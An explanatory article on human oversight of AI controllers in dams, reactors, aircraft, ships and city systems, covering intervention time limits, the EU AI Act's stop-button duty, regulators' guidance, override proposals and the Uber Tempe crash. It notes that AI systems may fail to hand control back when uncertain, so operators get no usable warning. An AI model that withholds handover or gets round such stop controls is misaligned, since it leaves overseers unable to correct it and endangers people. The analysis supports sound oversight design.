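While a reactor's two-minute steam-release timer runs, operators know which signals started it and when the valves will open. A learned model may combine hundreds of readings through millions of numerical weights, so operators have no short list of conditions to compare with the instruments.

In an invented example, a dam gate starts to open while the reservoir is at its normal level, and the operator has three minutes to stop it before the river becomes dangerous. If the gate follows a fixed rule, the operator needs 20 seconds to notice the movement, 40 to see that the reservoir is too low to justify opening the gate, 20 to decide and 10 to stop it. This takes 90 seconds in total, which leaves a 90-second margin.

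Now suppose a learned model controls the gate and also uses rainfall radar and upstream river gauges. It may have detected a flood that the operator doesn't know about, or it may be wrong. If checking the radar and gauges takes four minutes instead of 40 seconds, the total rises to 4 minutes and 50 seconds, and the operator is almost two minutes too late.

Longer checks also make more responses late. In the earlier alarm example, doubling the median response time would raise the share of responses that miss a 60-second window from 19% to 50%.

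At the dam, the operator could stop the gate first and check afterwards, which works well because a flood usually leaves time to reopen it. This approach works badly if stopping is as dangerous as continuing, as with emergency cooling at a reactor or an aircraft's pull-up close to the ground. The operator then has to know whether the model is right before acting.

A learned model that engineers freeze after training can give the same output every time it receives the same input. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes such models from those that keep learning in service, which could change after the operator has got used to them. Fixed logic can also surprise people, as it did in the Qantas pitch-downs, but investigators could trace those to a specific 1.2-second rule, and Airbus could rewrite it. A learned model may have no such rule to find, so engineers may have to retrain it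 and test it again.

If designers have the model explain its answers, a convincing explanation can make a wrong answer harder to reject. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from a machine-learning model. When the model was wrong, simple explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate. The clinicians did not have to act before a physical process ran its course, so the result doesn't show how explanations affect response times.

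Operators also can't assume that the model will signal in time that they need to intervene. EDPS warns that a system may not hand over control when it is uncertain, especially if it wasn't designed to. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, a system in conditions unlike its training data may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Operators may then get no usable warning before the harmful action.

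One way to avoid these long checks is to put conventional limits around the model. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that covers using non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. If a dam's gate had a slow motor, for example, the operator might still not know why the gate was moving, but would know how quickly the river could rise.

### The EU's requirement for a stop button

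Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They should remain aware of automation bias, which the law specifically mentions.

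High-risk systems include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that can open a hydropower dam's gates would probably be high-risk, because a malfunction could endanger people downstream. A model that only forecasts rainfall probably would not, although operators may rely on it when they decide whether to open the gates. A dam built only for flood control is harder to classify, since it supplies neither water nor electricity.

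These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect six days earlier (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the original law's other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

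Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum time to intervene. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. These could reasonably include how quickly harm occurs. But a developer could install a working stop button and still leave operators too little time to use it. Whether that counts as effective oversight will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the law.

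The safe state may be even harder to define than the time limit. A turbine can usually stop safely, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and the closed valves at Fukushima were safe only if a pipe had broken. A stop button for an AI controller therefore often has to switch to something else, such as a simpler controller or manual control, and the operator needs enough time to take over.

### What other regulators expect

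In December 2025 the US cyber-security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several other national agencies published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. They recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, and advise against letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make safety decisions. They also favour designs that send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control system. An AI system connected this way can advise but cannot open a valve, so operators don't have to stop it in time, though they may still follow bad advice from it.

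In 2023, the NRC began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides to see whether they could accommodate AI. It concluded in 2024 that they were generally sufficient but some areas might need clarification or more guidance. An NRC data scientist gave a similar assessment in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), which reported that the agency was considering more specific requirements.

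One gap concerns testing before a plant operates. Nuclear Engineering International reports that AI in safety systems would need full tests, including tests of software malfunction and fail-safe design. Another gap concerns guides on keeping control rooms habitable, with clean air and low radiation. An autonomous plant might have no one in the control room, but the room would still need to be safe for a person who has to drive there and take over.

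The NRC's earlier AI plan described a scale that runs from AI that helps people decide, through AI that decides under human supervision, to AI that decides without human intervention. The scale doesn't include response times. The NRC's ordinary rules would presumably still apply, so a plant that relied on operators to correct an AI system would have to show that the operators had enough time to do so. The role of people in remote and autonomous operation was still under discussion at the NRC's 2026 conference, in a session called *Me, Myself, and AI*.

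Aviation regulators are also starting with limited uses. EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them, including systems that decide and act under a person's supervision, but leaves more autonomous systems for later. The AI Act's detailed requirements mostly don't apply to aircraft directly, but EU lawmakers must take them into account when they write aviation rules on AI. Neither EASA's guidance nor the FAA's roadmap sets a general minimum time for a pilot to intervene.

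The time operators have to override an automated action varies so much between machines that a single minimum would make little sense. A more useful rule would require developers to state how long operators have and to test whether ordinary operators can respond in that time.

### Matching oversight to the job

Sharma and Pursiainen match four oversight modes to infrastructure jobs, and their matches mostly fit the engineering record. For example, they require approval before an AI system restores power after a blackout, because an error could do major damage.

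Their case for having a person supervise routine operation is weaker, because it relies on someone noticing when a normally steady system fails.

Switching between modes creates another risk. An AI system might run a water network under supervision until a pipe bursts, then start requiring approval. An operator who hasn't noticed the switch may wait for the system to close a valve while the system waits for approval. A clear announcement would help, but operators are most likely to miss one during a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen argue for the modes and call for simulations and exercises, but they don't test whether operators could manage the switches.

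### A right to pause the system

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes giving operators, city officials and residents' representatives the power to suspend automated control of electricity, buildings and traffic signals.

| Who can pause the system | Reason | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate danger to people or the system | 4 hours |
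| City official | Unfair, inaccessible or poor service beyond an agreed limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board | Serious, persistent or widespread harm | 30 days |

Residents could request a pause, but longer pauses would need a decision by the official or the board. During a pause, a simpler controller would take over, which engineers would have to test beforehand. Traffic lights, for example, would switch to fixed timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. This deals with the safe-state problem better than a stop button alone, because the operator knows what will replace the AI.

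Mushkani tested the idea only in simulations with synthetic data. In one, a power shortage left customers without 76.5 megawatt-hours of electricity in a day. Under the original controller, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 49.7 megawatt-hours of that total. The override reduced their loss to 14.2, and other customers lost correspondingly more. In another simulation, the median pedestrian wait fell from 90 seconds to 56, while the average vehicle delay rose by six seconds.

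The simulation's design partly determined the electricity result. Mushkani gave the original controller cost weights that disadvantaged the protected customers, and the replacement had a rule that limited the disparity. The simulation shows that the rule can work as intended, but not that officials would notice a real problem and act on it quickly.

The time limits also control how long a pause lasts, not how long people have to start one. A 72-hour pause can stop a system from treating a neighbourhood unfairly for months, but city officials would decide far too late to stop a dam gate within three minutes. Only the duty engineer's power could help in that case. The system needs a rule for what happens when a pause ends. If a four-hour suspension expires at 3 a.m. and the AI restarts automatically, the same fault could return when fewer people are watching.

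### A cautious manoeuvre until a person takes over

A third proposal uses AI to give the operator more time. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, developed a system that moves an uncrewed boat cautiously after an alert until a person takes over. They designed it around draft international rules for autonomous ships, which require the ship to enter a preset fallback state and notify the operator if it leaves the conditions it was designed for. The operator must be able to take control immediately, and the ship can't change its voyage plan without approval.

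People may need a long time to take over. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people sometimes needed more than 20 seconds to take over an automated inland vessel, even in simple situations. A survey suggested that crews on merchant ships might need minutes, partly because they have to walk to the controls. Stopping the ship until someone is ready can itself be dangerous.

The boat's system works in four steps after an alert.

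1. It takes one camera image and identifies the water.
2. It draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of the shore and other obstacles.
3. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, chooses one path or tells the boat to hold its position.
4. The boat follows the path at one knot, about half a metre a second, until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alert clears.

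The model can choose only from paths that the conventional software has already checked. If its output is late, missing or invalid, or if there are no paths to choose from, the boat holds its position. The operator therefore has to anticipate only a few simple movements.

Christensen and colleagues tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. Twenty showed real diver-warning flags or people in the water. For the other 20, they used AI to add fires or warning signs to real photographs. At least 11 people rated the possible paths in each scene.

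| How the system chose | Acceptable to raters | Among raters' best choices | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| Faster model | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | Almost none |
| Always take the path furthest to the right | 50% | 13% | Almost none |

The most accurate model did better than the two simple rules, but it still made an unacceptable choice in about a third of the scenes. It made acceptable choices in only seven to nine more scenes than the rules did, so a different set of scenes could change the result considerably. The models did worst with diver flags and people in the water, which were small and easy to confuse with buoys, but they rarely missed a fire.

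The models also described scenes better than they acted on them. The best model scored 0.87 out of 1, as graded by another AI model, for recognising the hazard, explaining it and suggesting a response. A sensible explanation on the operator's screen is therefore weak evidence that the boat has chosen the right path.

In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the boat was on average 0.3 metres closer to the fire after 10 seconds, but 3.5 metres farther away after a minute. The one-minute average includes a gain of 19.5 metres in one scene, and the other nine averaged about 1.7 metres. The simulated clock appears to start when the boat begins to move, so these figures leave out the 16 seconds the model took to choose. An operator who took over after 20 seconds would gain almost nothing from the manoeuvre, while one who needed several minutes might gain more.

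The team also tried the whole sequence five times on the water, with a diver flag as the hazard. The boat followed the chosen path, and the operator then took control and docked it. But a person raised each alert, so the trial didn't test whether the boat could detect a hazard in time. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, so if an operator could take over in 20 seconds, the manoeuvre meant to protect the boat in the meantime would start about ten seconds after the operator could have taken control.

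A faster model would give the boat more time to move before the operator takes over. If the operator takes over after 20 seconds, the seven-second model leaves 13 seconds, in which the boat could cover about 7 metres. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate. For now, it may be better for the boat to follow a simple rule for the first few seconds, then switch to the model's choice if the operator still hasn't responded.

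A temporary action helps only if it gives the operator more time than it uses. Such an action could work at a dam, where a controller might hold a gate in position until someone checks the water level. It is harder to use in an aircraft close to the ground, which may have no manoeuvre that is safe for long enough.

### Does human oversight only shift the blame?

Critics of human oversight argue that it can protect companies better than it protects the public. A company can give an operator a stop button and responsibility for the outcome, but too little time, information or authority to use the button well. When the system fails, the company can blame the operator. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

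In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software didn't identify her as a pedestrian. It recognised that a crash was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, then held back braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. The car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact.

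Nobody could have responded to that alert in time, but the driver was supposed to be watching the road and had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. It also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for doing too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The legal outcome put far more of the blame on the driver than the NTSB's findings did.

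Operators can also lack the authority to step in. EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into groups to determine how much help they received. Employment advisers could officially change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. More time would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited changes.

Removing the person would not solve this problem, because people outside the system would still need someone to correct its mistakes. A better solution is for regulators to ensure that operators actually have the time and authority that go with their position. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) defines meaningful human control as a combination of understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that investigators can trace. The definition includes the ability to make informed choices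 "within adequate timeframes", but the paper doesn't give a number.

A regulator could make this testable by requiring the company to state how much notice the operator gets and to show that randomly chosen operators can respond in that time, as the NRC advises for manual actions during fires. The system would also have to record when each notice appeared, what the operator could see, and when the stop control took effect. If the log showed an alert 0.2 seconds before a crash, the company could not claim that the alert had given the driver a chance to respond.

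It is harder to test whether operators have the authority to stop an AI system than whether they have the time. EDPS reports experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness when they used AI recommendations. A dam operator with enough time to stop an AI system might similarly hesitate if every false alarm costs the company money. Regulators could require companies to protect staff who stop the system in good faith, and check how managers treated those who did.
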